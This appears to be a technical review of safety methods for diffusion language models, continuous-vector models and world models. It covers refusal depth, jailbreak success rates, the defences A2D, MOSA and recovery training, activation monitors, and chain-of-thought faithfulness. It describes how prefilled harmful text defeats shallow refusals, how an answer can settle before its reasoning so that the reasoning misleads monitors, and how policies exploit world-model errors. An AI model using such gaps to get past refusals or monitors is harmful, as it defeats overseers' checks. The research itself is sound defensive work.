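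Even with exact likelihoods, an estimate of one in a million from 500 draws does not guarantee that the true probability is that low. The copy may rarely produce one kind of harmful answer that the original model produces more often, and 500 draws may contain none of it. The developer can guard against this by drawing each answer from the original model with probability one half and from the copy otherwise. No ratio can then exceed 2, but if no harmful answer turns up in n draws, the guaranteed limit is 6/n, twice the limit from sampling only the original model. A much lower limit requires an assumption about outputs the developer has not seen.

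Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They estimated how often a model that always picks its most likely next token would pick a particular token when given a random prompt. They used models with one to four layers so that they could check the estimates against about 4.3 billion samples, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Their importance sampling searches for prompts that trigger the token, which requires the exact probability of every prompt but not of any output. They knew the prompt probabilities because they had designed the distributions themselves, but a provider doesn't know them for real users' prompts.

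Their second approach splits the network's final activations into two parts and combines parts from different prompts, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent. It did worse than importance sampling, though both beat plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest events because it never finds a triggering prompt, while recombination tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the less dangerous error for a safety claim. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so a 1 in 100,000 event might become five stages with a 1 in 10 chance each. The method usually has less bias, but it relies on a fitted model of what the activations look like.

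A related technique, splitting, might suit diffusion models because it needs no likelihoods. Whenever a partly filled draft looks dangerous, the program continues it in ten separate runs and counts each result as a tenth. The weighted share of harmful outputs is correct on average for any sampler that makes random choices. How much computation this saves depends on recognising dangerous drafts early. Harmful outputs whose drafts look harmless get no extra runs, so the method is no better than plain sampling for those.

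## Safety training and monitoring that assume left-to-right text

Some safety methods depend on the order in which a model writes, not on likelihoods. Refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins, and a model's written reasoning is informative largely because it comes before the answer. Better likelihood estimates wouldn't fix either method for a diffusion model, because the sampler could still write the middle of an answer before its opening, even if an auditor used DUEL to compute the exact log-likelihood of every answer.

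### Refusals begin at the first token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into an answer safety training reaches. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. A similar opening prevented most harmful answers even in the base model, which had no safety training. That model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", presumably because it had learned in pretraining how such a sentence usually continues.

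Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between their next-token predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. If a harmful answer was already under way, the trained models often continued it.

A made-up example shows why shallow training can still look effective. Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal opening from 0.1 to 0.99 and changes nothing else. If harmful content follows 2% of refusal openings and 70% of other openings, the rate of harmful answers falls from 63% to 2.7%. An autoregressive model has to write the opening first, so making refusal openings more likely also makes the rest of the answer less likely to be harmful.

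Training also does little to teach the model more than this. People who write example answers hardly ever start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful openings, so it has few chances to learn to recover from them.

Safety training can extend past the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, which made several kinds of attack less effective. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how strongly the model suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, so shallow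 training may fail mainly because it doesn't link this recognition to a refusal.

### Depth in steps instead of positions

A masked diffusion model can generate any part of the answer first. If the sampler has already fixed some words in the middle, the model predicts the opening from the prompt and those words, and refusal training may hardly have changed that prediction. Refusal training therefore gives incomplete protection, as published attacks on several diffusion models confirm.

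In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated the KL measurement on two versions of LLaDA with 150 harmful prompts. The divergence from the base model was high in the earliest denoising steps and fell quickly, whether the sampler filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random. The safety training had mainly changed the model's predictions when the answer was still almost blank, wherever its first tokens appeared.

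Ordinary use rarely exposes this weakness because current samplers mostly work from left to right. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) recorded which positions LLaDA filled while writing 128-token answers. The average position rose almost linearly with the number of steps for both harmless and harmful prompts, and two other diffusion models showed the same tendency. The weakness matters more in products that let users supply part of a text and have the model fill in the rest, an ability that is one of the main attractions of diffusion.

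### A2D: an end-of-text signal at any position

A2D, the method of Jeung and colleagues, trains the model to stop at any point in a harmful answer. Training masks tokens in the harmful answer at a random rate and sets the end-of-text token as the correct prediction for every masked position. For safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests, the correct predictions are still the original tokens. As in pretraining, the masking rate varies so that the model trains on drafts at every stage of completion.

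A2D also avoids the problem of lowering a lower bound, because it uses the ordinary denoising loss and only raises the probability of its targets. The probabilities at each blank sum to 1, so if the end-of-text token has probability 0.99, all other tokens share the remaining 0.01, however an attacker or the model words the harmful text. If this held for every harmful draft, it would protect the model under any filling order, but experiments can check only a sample.

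Jeung and colleagues trained on 30,000 examples. The table shows results before and after A2D, in per cent, with attack success averaged over five kinds of test:

| Model | Attack success | General knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2 → 6.8 | 66.6 → 66.2 | 41.4 → 40.6 | 32.6 → 35.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4 → 9.1 | 66.4 → 66.9 | 46.9 → 44.8 | 32.0 → 35.6 |
| Dream | 40.2 → 2.8 | 63.0 → 62.2 | 57.2 → 55.9 | 57.4 → 57.4 |

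Jeung and colleagues' method, which uses the end-of-text token as a stop signal, lowered mathematics scores by one or two points. Ordinary refusal training protected LLaDA less and hurt its mathematics more, leaving average attack success at 51.5% and the mathematics score at 37.0%. VRPO, trained on safety preferences, reduced attack success to 21.6%. When Jeung and colleagues used a common word, a rare word or an unused symbol as the stop signal, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was 3 to 8 points lower than with the end-of-text token, which models already routinely produce as padding.

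A2D refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous. On 70 long prompts of this kind, LLaDA's rate of helpful answers fell from 55.7% to 47.1% and Dream's fell slightly, while LLaDA 1.5's rose. A2D therefore seems likely to cause some over-refusal on longer requests.

### Refusals in the middle of the answer

In tests on LLaDA, Xie and colleagues found that the middle of an answer influenced its overall safety more than the opening did, and that people who could change only the prompt had little control over the middle. Their method, MOSA (AAAI 2026), therefore trains the model to write a refusal somewhere between tokens 20 and 60 when the request is harmful. Each refusal sentence ends with the end-of-text token, so even an answer that starts badly stays short.

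MOSA scores a refusal sentence and a harmful one by sliding each along the window, adding up the network's log-probabilities for its tokens at each placement, and keeping the highest total. The reward is the refusal's score minus the harmful sentence's score, and a KL penalty limits other changes. MOSA still needs probabilities, but only for a short phrase at given positions, not for a whole answer. Training on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two A100 chips.

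Eight attacks that change only the prompt succeeded on 57–80% of AdvBench requests against the original LLaDA. The same training aimed at the opening tokens reduced that range to 22–36%, and MOSA reduced it to 4–14%. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.3% on GSM8K, from 66.4% to 65.9% on MMLU and from 32.8% to 30.4% on HumanEval. The refusals can make the rest of an answer incoherent, but this matters little if the request was harmful.

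### Training to recover

MOSA trains only on answers that begin from a blank text. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) argue that this leaves out the drafts that matter most, those that already contain some harmful words. Lowering the probability of a harmful answer from a blank start does not necessarily lower it from such a draft.

The recovery training takes a harmful answer from an existing dataset, masks most of it, and has the model complete this draft. A reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness, and GRPO uses the scores to update the model. The drafts contain more of the harmful answer as training goes on, because a model that started with the hardest cases would too rarely produce a safe answer to learn from.

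To measure the effect, Yamabe and Sakuma let LLaDA complete drafts with different amounts of harmful text. This is the share of finished answers that GPT-4o judged harmful, in per cent:

| Training | Blank start | About 4 of 128 tokens | About 16 tokens | About 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.0 | 44.0 | 88.7 | 96.7 |
| DPO | 4.3 | 26.0 | 81.7 | 95.3 |
| MOSA | 0.0 | 24.0 | 79.7 | 94.7 |
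| Same reward, blank starts only | 1.7 | 22.0 | 76.7 | 92.3 |
| Recovery training | 0.0 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 50.7 |

All five versions look safe from a blank start, so a standard safety test would show little difference between them. The last two rows differ only in the starting drafts, which is strong evidence that the drafts caused the improvement. Recovery training still fails about half the time once a quarter of the answer is harmful, and Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that no safe text would fit around so many fixed words. A2D avoids this problem because an end-of-text token doesn't need to fit the surrounding sentence. On one attack that both groups tested with JailbreakBench requests, the success rate against LLaDA was 1.3% after A2D and 35.7% after recovery training, although answer lengths differed between the experiments.

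The average score on eleven benchmarks hardly changed, at 52.2% before recovery training and 52.6% after, but some scores fell. HumanEval dropped from 22.0% to 17.1%, or 8 fewer of its 164 programming problems solved, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped from 74.4% to 71.6%. TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, rose by almost 6 points.

These defences all assume that a filled token stays in place. A model like DiffusionGemma can replace harmful words it has already written, which might make recovery easier. But its drafts contain random tokens instead of blanks, so developers would have to adapt the training.

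### What a monitor can see in a draft

A monitor on an autoregressive model sees only the tokens written so far, which are final. A monitor on a diffusion model can see the tokens filled so far, the network's current guess for every other position, and its internal activations for the whole text, all of which change at each step. The guesses can be informative very early. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, it predicted padding for every position beyond about 55, and the finished answer had 50 tokens.

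A2D uses one of these guesses to monitor for harm, because its training makes the end-of-text probability rise when a draft turns harmful. Jeung and colleagues read this probability at the leftmost blank after the first step, since later positions also predict end-of-text in short harmless answers. Stopping whenever it exceeded 0.9 made refusals six times faster and wrongly stopped responses to 1.6% of the XSTest prompts. The check isn't independent of A2D's training, though, and would probably miss the same kinds of harm.

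*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations instead. At each denoising step, it averages the activations over all positions and applies a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of them and classifies the case as unsafe if the sum is above zero. When the sum is close to zero, the probe can barely separate safe from unsafe, and Liu and colleagues call this a hesitation step. For example, if the sums over five steps are 1.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −1.1 and the margin around zero is 0.5, the middle three are hesitation steps.

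The number of hesitation steps predicts when the probe will be wrong. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 30 points lower on the cases with the most hesitation steps than on those with the fewest. D²-Monitor therefore passes cases with many hesitation steps to a larger probe that reads only that part of the process. This worked better than choosing cases by the entropy or confidence of the model's token predictions. The table shows F1 scores for LLaDA 8B Instruct, in per cent:

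| Monitor | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last step only | 86.6 | 76.0 |
| Linear probe, average of all steps | 87.6 | 77.2 |
| Recurrent network reading all steps | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| D²-Monitor, best version | 89.5 | 90.3 |

D²-Monitor takes little compute to run, using fewer than a million parameters per case on average. When both are trained on data similar to the test data, it roughly matches Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier with a billion parameters, on most of the models tested. Llama Guard does better on unfamiliar data. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 80.4% on ToxicChat, compared with 71.6% to 75.3% for D²-Monitor.

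A more basic limitation is that the labels in these datasets describe the prompts, not the model's answers. D²-Monitor learns to detect harmful requests, which a classifier could in principle do before the model writes anything. The results don't show whether it can distinguish refusal from compliance, which is the most important ability for a monitor of half-finished text. Averaging over all the steps added only about one point to the linear probe's scores here, and on LLaDA 1.5 it slightly lowered the WildGuardMix score.

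### Answers that settle before the reasoning

Many oversight plans rely on reading a model's chain of thought. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes the usual assumption that the model writes the reasoning from the prompt, then the answer from the prompt and the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the reasoning. Autoregressive models can violate this condition, but they have to write the reasoning before the answer. In a diffusion model, the sampler can settle the answer first and then fill in reasoning that fits it.

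Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, measured when LLaDA's top prediction first matched the correct answer to a GSM8K problem. This happened within the first half of the steps in 97.2% of cases with random filling, and in 24.2% with confidence-based filling in blocks, which is closer to normal use. *Just on Time* (2026) also builds on the observation that predictions often stabilise well before the last step.

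The 97.2% figure is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it seems. It covers only problems the model eventually got right, and the answer may change after it first matches the correct one. Halfway through random filling, about half of the text is already in place, including much of the reasoning, so the answer could well depend on that reasoning. However, Li and colleagues found that answer tokens change less often than reasoning tokens and tend to settle earlier.

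*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested faithfulness more directly by giving LLaDA 500 factual claims with evidence and prompting it for a verdict and a short justification of each. LLaDA produced its final verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Delaying the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification overturned correct verdicts.

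Devasier also fixed a wrong verdict in advance and let the model fill in the justification. In 56% of cases the model produced a faulty argument for the wrong verdict, and in the other 44% its justification contradicted the verdict. When the model then predicted the verdict from these justifications, its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% from justifications written by people. The verdict therefore responds to the justification when the justification comes first, which it normally doesn't. These results come from 64-token outputs of one model on a task that needs little reasoning. An early answer may be less likely when a task needs a long calculation.

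### Reading the steps as well as the text

On one reading, these results mean that an overseer learns less from a diffusion model's reasoning. In the finished text, a conclusion can seem to come from an argument that the model wrote only after reaching that conclusion. In an even clearer case, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it, so a step in the calculation was missing from the finished text.

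The same experiments also suggest that early commitment to an answer is easier to monitor in a diffusion model, because developers can read the prediction at the answer's position after every step. An autoregressive model may also settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning, but its text doesn't show when. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses a diffusion model's answer predictions to score unfinished reasoning, and these scores tracked correctness better than those of a specialised reward model.

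The intermediate steps can also show that an answer depended on reasoning. DiffusionGemma had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining why. By the fourth step its top prediction was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the square roots and corrected the answer to 8. The finished text doesn't show this order because it puts the answer first.

How much of the process is readable depends on what the model passes from one step to the next. Besides tokens, DiffusionGemma passes on a vector for each position, an average of token embeddings weighted by their predicted probabilities. Engels and colleagues measured opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between two readable states. DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if the intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. To test whether they are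 readable, the researchers kept only the tokens with a probability above 0.03 in each vector, and benchmark performance didn't fall. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position.

They also gave monitors the finished reasoning and answers of both models, and the monitors did about equally well with each. This is reassuring for current use, but the outputs spanned many 256-token blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order. The test could miss an answer that settles early within a single block.

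The hopeful reading therefore holds only for overseers who can see the intermediate states. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that reason partly without text in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They found that the task and the monitor's access to internals mattered more than the form of the reasoning. Developers could log the step at which each answer settles and treat reasoning that appears later as a justification, not as a record of how the model reached the answer. Monitors would have a lot to read, since 12 steps over a 256-token block produce 3,072 top predictions. Engels and colleagues didn't test whether monitors do better with access to the intermediate states, and they warn that larger blocks or heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes could make these states harder to read in future models.

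## World models and models that predict continuous vectors

DiffusionGemma produces tokens that an overseer can read, even in its intermediate steps. Some newer language models compute whole steps in vectors that correspond to no tokens, and world models often predict vectors instead of text or pixels. A KL penalty or a preference loss compares two probability distributions. In these designs, those distributions could be over texts, hidden vectors, actions or predicted futures, and a penalty on one kind may not constrain the others.

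### CALM: four tokens in one vector

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CALM, a language model that writes several tokens at once. Its autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and a decoder that recovers them with more than 99.9% accuracy. At each step, a Transformer reads the text so far, and a small network called the generative head combines the Transformer's output with random noise to produce the next vector. The decoder then converts that vector into four tokens, so a 256-token answer takes 64 steps.

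A group of four tokens still has a probability, which is the share of noise values that lead to it. But there is no softmax from which to read that probability, so the sequence likelihood exists and is intractable. CALM's training loss therefore uses only samples. If y is the correct vector and x and x′ are two independent draws from the head, the loss is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - y\| \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\|x - x'\|$$

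This is the negative of a quantity called the energy score, which has nothing to do with the energies of energy-based models. The first term rewards draws close to the correct vector, and the second rewards variety. Suppose the correct value is a single number, 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| Model's output | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
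| 0 or 1, equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The loss is lowest only when the model's distribution matches the data. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) had already used this property to train image models. The property depends on the exponent applied to the distances. With squared distances, only the mean would matter, so if the data's mean were 0.5, a model that always outputs 0.5 would do as well as one with the right distribution. When Shao and colleagues tried squared distances, the model learned nothing useful.

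### Evaluating and tuning CALM from samples

Perplexity requires likelihoods, so Shao and colleagues evaluate CALM with the Brier score, 2P(y) − Σ P(x)², where y is the correct text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7 and one other token 0.3, the score is 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82. P(y) is the chance that a sample equals the correct text, and the sum is the chance that two samples agree, so two samples are enough to estimate both without bias. Their metric, BrierLM, combines the scores for stretches of one to four tokens. In ordinary Transformers, which allow both measurements, BrierLM correlated at −0.966 with the usual likelihood-based loss.

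The largest CALM, with 1.82 billion parameters, had a BrierLM of 8.53, compared with 8.98 for an 849-million-parameter Transformer. The CALM model needed 13% less computation to train and 37% less per generated token.

BrierLM can't replace the log-likelihoods in preference tuning, because two samples of a whole answer almost never match. It is also a poor safety measure, because a model that produces a dangerous phrase with probability 0.001 when the correct probability is zero loses only one or two millionths of a point on the underlying Brier score.

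A KL penalty for CALM should ideally compare distributions over texts rather than over vectors, because many vectors decode to the same tokens. The decoder tolerates noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each of the 128 dimensions. If two models produce Gaussian vectors with that spread, and their means differ by 0.1 in every dimension, the KL divergence between their vector distributions is 7.1 nats, even though the models would nearly always write the same text.

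Shao and colleagues did not preference-tune CALM. They point out that reinforcement learning normally raises the log-probability of rewarded samples, which CALM cannot compute, and they leave a sample-based replacement to future work. Best-of-n should work unchanged. Reward-weighted fine-tuning should also work if the energy loss replaces the denoising loss. In theory it would still reach the KL-regularised optimum, but they did not test this.

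The closest experiment comes from chemistry. *Reinforcement learning amortizes transition-state physics into one-step flow models* (2026) tunes a generator that turns noise into a result in one step. Like CALM's head, the generator has no tractable likelihood ratio. The paper adapts DiffusionNFT's method of learning from both good and bad samples, and explicitly does not claim that training reaches the policy with the highest expected reward.

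Continuous language models that denoise over several steps are easier to tune. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) uses a model that turns noise into token embeddings and picks tokens only at the end. Each denoising step adds Gaussian noise, so path-based training applies almost directly. The paper's main method instead trains a critic, a network that predicts from a partly denoised text whether the final answer will be correct. It then updates the language model along the gradient that raises this prediction. This gradient is much less noisy, but its quality depends on the critic, which is continually retrained on fresh outputs.

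The method improved the model on four kinds of puzzles with checkable answers. Han and colleagues also tried GRPO and found the KL penalty unnecessary, which is unsurprising when a program checks the answers. *Text Generation as Continuous Latent Dynamics via Reinforcement Learning* describes another continuous design, but its training objective includes a KL term from a pretrained language model.

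### Reasoning in hidden vectors

In Coconut (2024), a language model reasons without writing words by feeding its last hidden vector back in as the next input for several steps before it answers. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) explains that these steps have no probability density because each vector is a fixed function of what came before. Methods such as GRPO are therefore undefined for these steps.

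If the hidden vectors are fixed, preference tuning can still use exact likelihoods, because the probability of the visible text is the product of its token probabilities. DPO could even use the exact probability of an answer, whereas with written reasoning it would have to sum over every possible chain of thought. Yang and colleagues did not test this theoretical advantage with DPO.

They did test reinforcement learning. Their model, Switch, writes a special token to enter hidden reasoning and another to leave it. GRPO's ratios cover only the written tokens, but the gradient flows back through the hidden vectors. All the models in the table start from Qwen3-8B, and accuracy is in per cent:

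| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Written tokens per MATH-500 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 46.6 | 76.1 | 10 |
| CoLaR, a later method | 53.6 | 78.5 | 12 |
| Switch before reinforcement learning | 66.7 | 80.2 | 1,433 |
| Switch after reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 89.2 | 1,721 |
| Written reasoning, supervised training only | 80.6 | 88.6 | 2,079 |

Reinforcement learning clearly works here, but the comparison with Coconut is misleading because Switch still does much of its reasoning in words. The share of problems on which Switch used hidden reasoning also fell during training, from 81% to 58%.

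If a model always produces the same hidden vector for a given input, reinforcement learning has no alternative thoughts to compare. Several methods therefore add randomness, which again raises the question of how to compute the vectors' probability density. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLPO, which uses dropout to switch off random parts of the network so that repeated runs give different vectors. SLPO computes the mean and variance of four runs and scores each vector as if it came from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. The paper describes an exact likelihood for these vectors as an open question.

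SLPO raised the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on three arithmetic benchmarks only from 54.6% to 55.0%. The model had been trained with CODI, a successor to Coconut. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 60.6% to 62.2%. Gains were larger for the weaker Coconut version. A KL penalty built on SLPO's scores would compare two Gaussians, though neither model samples from them.

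Other designs make the density available from the start. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) draws each hidden thought from a Gaussian. Soft-GRPO (2025) makes each thought a weighted average of token embeddings, such as 70% "add" and 30% "multiply". It adds noise from a known distribution to the log-probabilities before computing the weights, so the noisy values have exact density ratios and a KL divergence at every step. As with denoising paths, the divergence over all the steps limits how far the distribution of answers can move.

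*Latent-GRPO* (2026) gives up this exactness for better training. Under an exact policy gradient, a component with negative noise can lose probability even when the answer was good. For noise of −0.5, the update is 1 − e^0.5 = −0.65 times the advantage. This is the correct update, because it moves the prediction towards the sampled value, which was lower. *Latent-GRPO* objects to this behaviour, so it makes the noise positive and reverses some gradients. It acknowledges that the result is a surrogate rather than an exact density.

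The method also addresses the averaging of different valid thoughts, a problem that written reasoning doesn't have. If "add first" and "multiply first" both lead to the right answer, training on both can produce an average thought from which the model can't continue either calculation. On difficult mathematics, the full method scored 4.27 points higher than GRPO with written reasoning, and its reasoning chains were less than a third as long.

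*Latent Thought Credit* (2026) generates several answers from the same hidden thought and scores the thought by their average reward.

Switch, SLPO and Latent-GRPO all train models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so it is unclear how well they would work with human preferences. A KL penalty on the written tokens would limit changes to the text these models write, but their hidden reasoning could change completely as long as the text stayed the same.

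### Policies trained inside a world model

A robot or game-playing agent can learn from imagined experience instead of acting in the real environment. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) traces the idea to Dyna, a design Richard Sutton published in 1990. In the Dreamer models, the best-known current systems, the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next state and the reward. After many such steps, an update makes the more rewarding actions more likely, and the cycle repeats. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), Dreamer 4 trains a Minecraft agent this way inside a video model that learned mostly from existing recordings.

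The policy is a separate network. If it chooses among key presses with a softmax, or draws joint movements from a Gaussian, its action probabilities are exact. A KL penalty on whole trajectories then needs no likelihood from the world model. A trajectory's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for the policy and the reference policy, so they cancel:

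$$\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Methods such as PPO therefore work without a bound on the likelihood, unless the policy is itself a diffusion or flow model, like the robot policies trained with FPO and DiPOD.

But training averages this sum over imagined states. Suppose the tuned policy differs from the reference only on wet floors, where the divergence is 2 nats per step. If the world model predicts a wet floor in 1% of steps but floors are actually wet in 30%, the measured divergence is 0.02 nats per step, while the true divergence is 0.6.

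Human preferences influence the policy through the reward, which is often predicted by a learned model too. *On Training in Imagination* analyses the reward model's noise and bias separately. Noise that averages to zero mostly slows learning, whereas bias can steer the policy towards the wrong behaviour.

### How policies exploit a world model's errors

In the classic example, from *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned copy of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the copy from firing. With very little randomness in the world model, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the copy but only 193 in the real game, fewer than an agent that moved at random managed. More randomness made such tricks unreliable, and the best agent trained that way survived for 1,092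 steps in the real game.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this kind of failure is hard to rule out. It defines a world model as exploitable if one policy has higher expected reward than another in the model but lower expected reward in the real environment. If the possible policies vary continuously, a world model either ranks all of them in the same order as the real environment or reverses at least one pair (leaving aside cases where every policy does equally well). This is because, unless the same small changes to a policy raise expected reward in both environments, some small change raises it in the model and lowers it in reality. The result holds even among policies that are close to the best.

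The theorem counts reversals of any size, including harmless ones, so a second result about large reversals is more useful. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions for any state and action. Suppose a reversal matters only if the two policies differ by more than ε in both environments. No such reversal can occur if the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

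$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, a model a hundred times as accurate. The paper has no experiments with learned world models, and its theorems cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

A world model needs to be accurate beyond its recorded data, because training changes which states the policy visits. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies in a world model that predicts video frames and success. A fixed world model fails most often on the states that a changed policy reaches, so the system feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model. MOReL, an older and more cautious method, ends an imagined rollout when it reaches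 a transition that the model is too uncertain about.

An ordinary KL penalty can also help if the reference policy collected the world model's training data, since staying close to that policy keeps the agent near states the model was trained on.

### One planning loop in V-JEPA 2

Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 that an agent should use its world model to predict the results of possible actions and choose those that minimize a cost function. His proposal relies on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict a learned representation of the future instead of the future image itself (*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, 2026). *VJEPA* (2026) notes that LeCun's hierarchical version specified neither a training objective nor a probabilistic meaning for its predictions.

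*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested planning of this kind on real robot arms. The encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video. A predictor then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video without rewards or success labels. To choose an action, the system works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into arrays of features, z and $z_g$.
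2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions from a Gaussian distribution. Each consists of seven numbers, which describe changes in the hand's position, its orientation and the gripper.
3. The predictor P estimates what the features will be after each action.
4. The cost of an action is the total absolute difference between the predicted and goal features, $\|P(a; s, z) - z_g\|_1$, where s is the current state of the arm's hand.
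5. The planner fits a new Gaussian to the candidates with the lowest costs and draws again, for ten rounds.
6. The robot carries out the mean of the last Gaussian, takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

Each action took 16 seconds to plan. (The planner can also search over sequences of actions, in which case the robot carries out only the first one.)

In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm always reached the target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved the cup to a new place in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, but in these pick-and-place trials the robot also received images of two intermediate goals. In one test, the correct move was about 10 cm, but the predicted cost was lowest for a move of about 5 cm. The robot can correct such errors because it observes the scene again after every action, whereas a policy trained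 in imagination may learn to depend on them.

Results in simulation have since improved. *Hamiltonian JEPA* (Zoabi, Ali and Wolf, 2026) reports a success rate of 91.9% on OGB-Cube, a block-moving benchmark, compared with 79.3% for a baseline.

### Preferences in the cost

This loop has no trained policy for DPO or PPO to change. The planner returns one action, so the KL divergence between two planners would be zero where they agree and infinite where they don't. Developers have to express preferences through the cost function instead. They could fit it to human comparisons of outcomes with the Bradley–Terry model, as for a reward model, or add a separate term that penalizes outcomes such as touching a person. Either approach works only if the features contain the relevant information. *V-JEPA 2* used only the distance to a goal image, so it did not test whether either approach keeps a robot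 safe.

Searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost also favors plans whose costs are underestimated. Suppose 800 plans are equally good and their predicted costs have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plan with the lowest predicted cost will have an error of about −3.2 on average. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) confirms that a lower predicted cost doesn't necessarily lead to reliable control.

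The counterpart of a KL penalty is a limit that keeps the planner close to situations covered by the predictor's training data. *V-JEPA 2* limits each action to about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in that data. This limit is simple and worked in the experiments, but it doesn't depend on the situation. Even a small movement can be unlike the training data, for example when the robot is next to a person.

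A more general version would add −β log p(a) to the cost, where p(a) is the probability of the action in the training data. If one plan has cost 2 and probability 0.001, another has cost 3 and probability 0.2, and β = 0.5, the totals are 5.45 and 3.80, so the planner chooses the second, more familiar plan. The action with the lowest total is also the most likely action under the KL-regularised optimum, with the training data as the reference and the negative cost as the reward. This method needs a model of p(a), and it favours actions that are common in the data even when they are bad.

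*WARP-JEPA* partly returns to using a trained policy. It trains networks to propose 32 candidate plans and uses the frozen world model to pick the best one. If the candidates are independent draws, the best-of-n bound applies, and the distribution of chosen plans diverges from the networks' proposal distribution by at most 2.50 nats. Developers could then make unwanted plans rarer by tuning the networks, although *WARP-JEPA* trains them for control, not human preferences.

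### Tuning the world model itself

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve the predictor. *RLVR-World* (2025) turns text or video into tokens and trains a sequence model to predict what follows an action. The reward measures how closely the prediction matches what happened. Because the model predicts tokens, it gives token probabilities, and a KL penalty would apply to its distribution over predicted futures. A JEPA that predicts a single vector has no such distribution. *VJEPA* proposes a probabilistic version, which could provide one.

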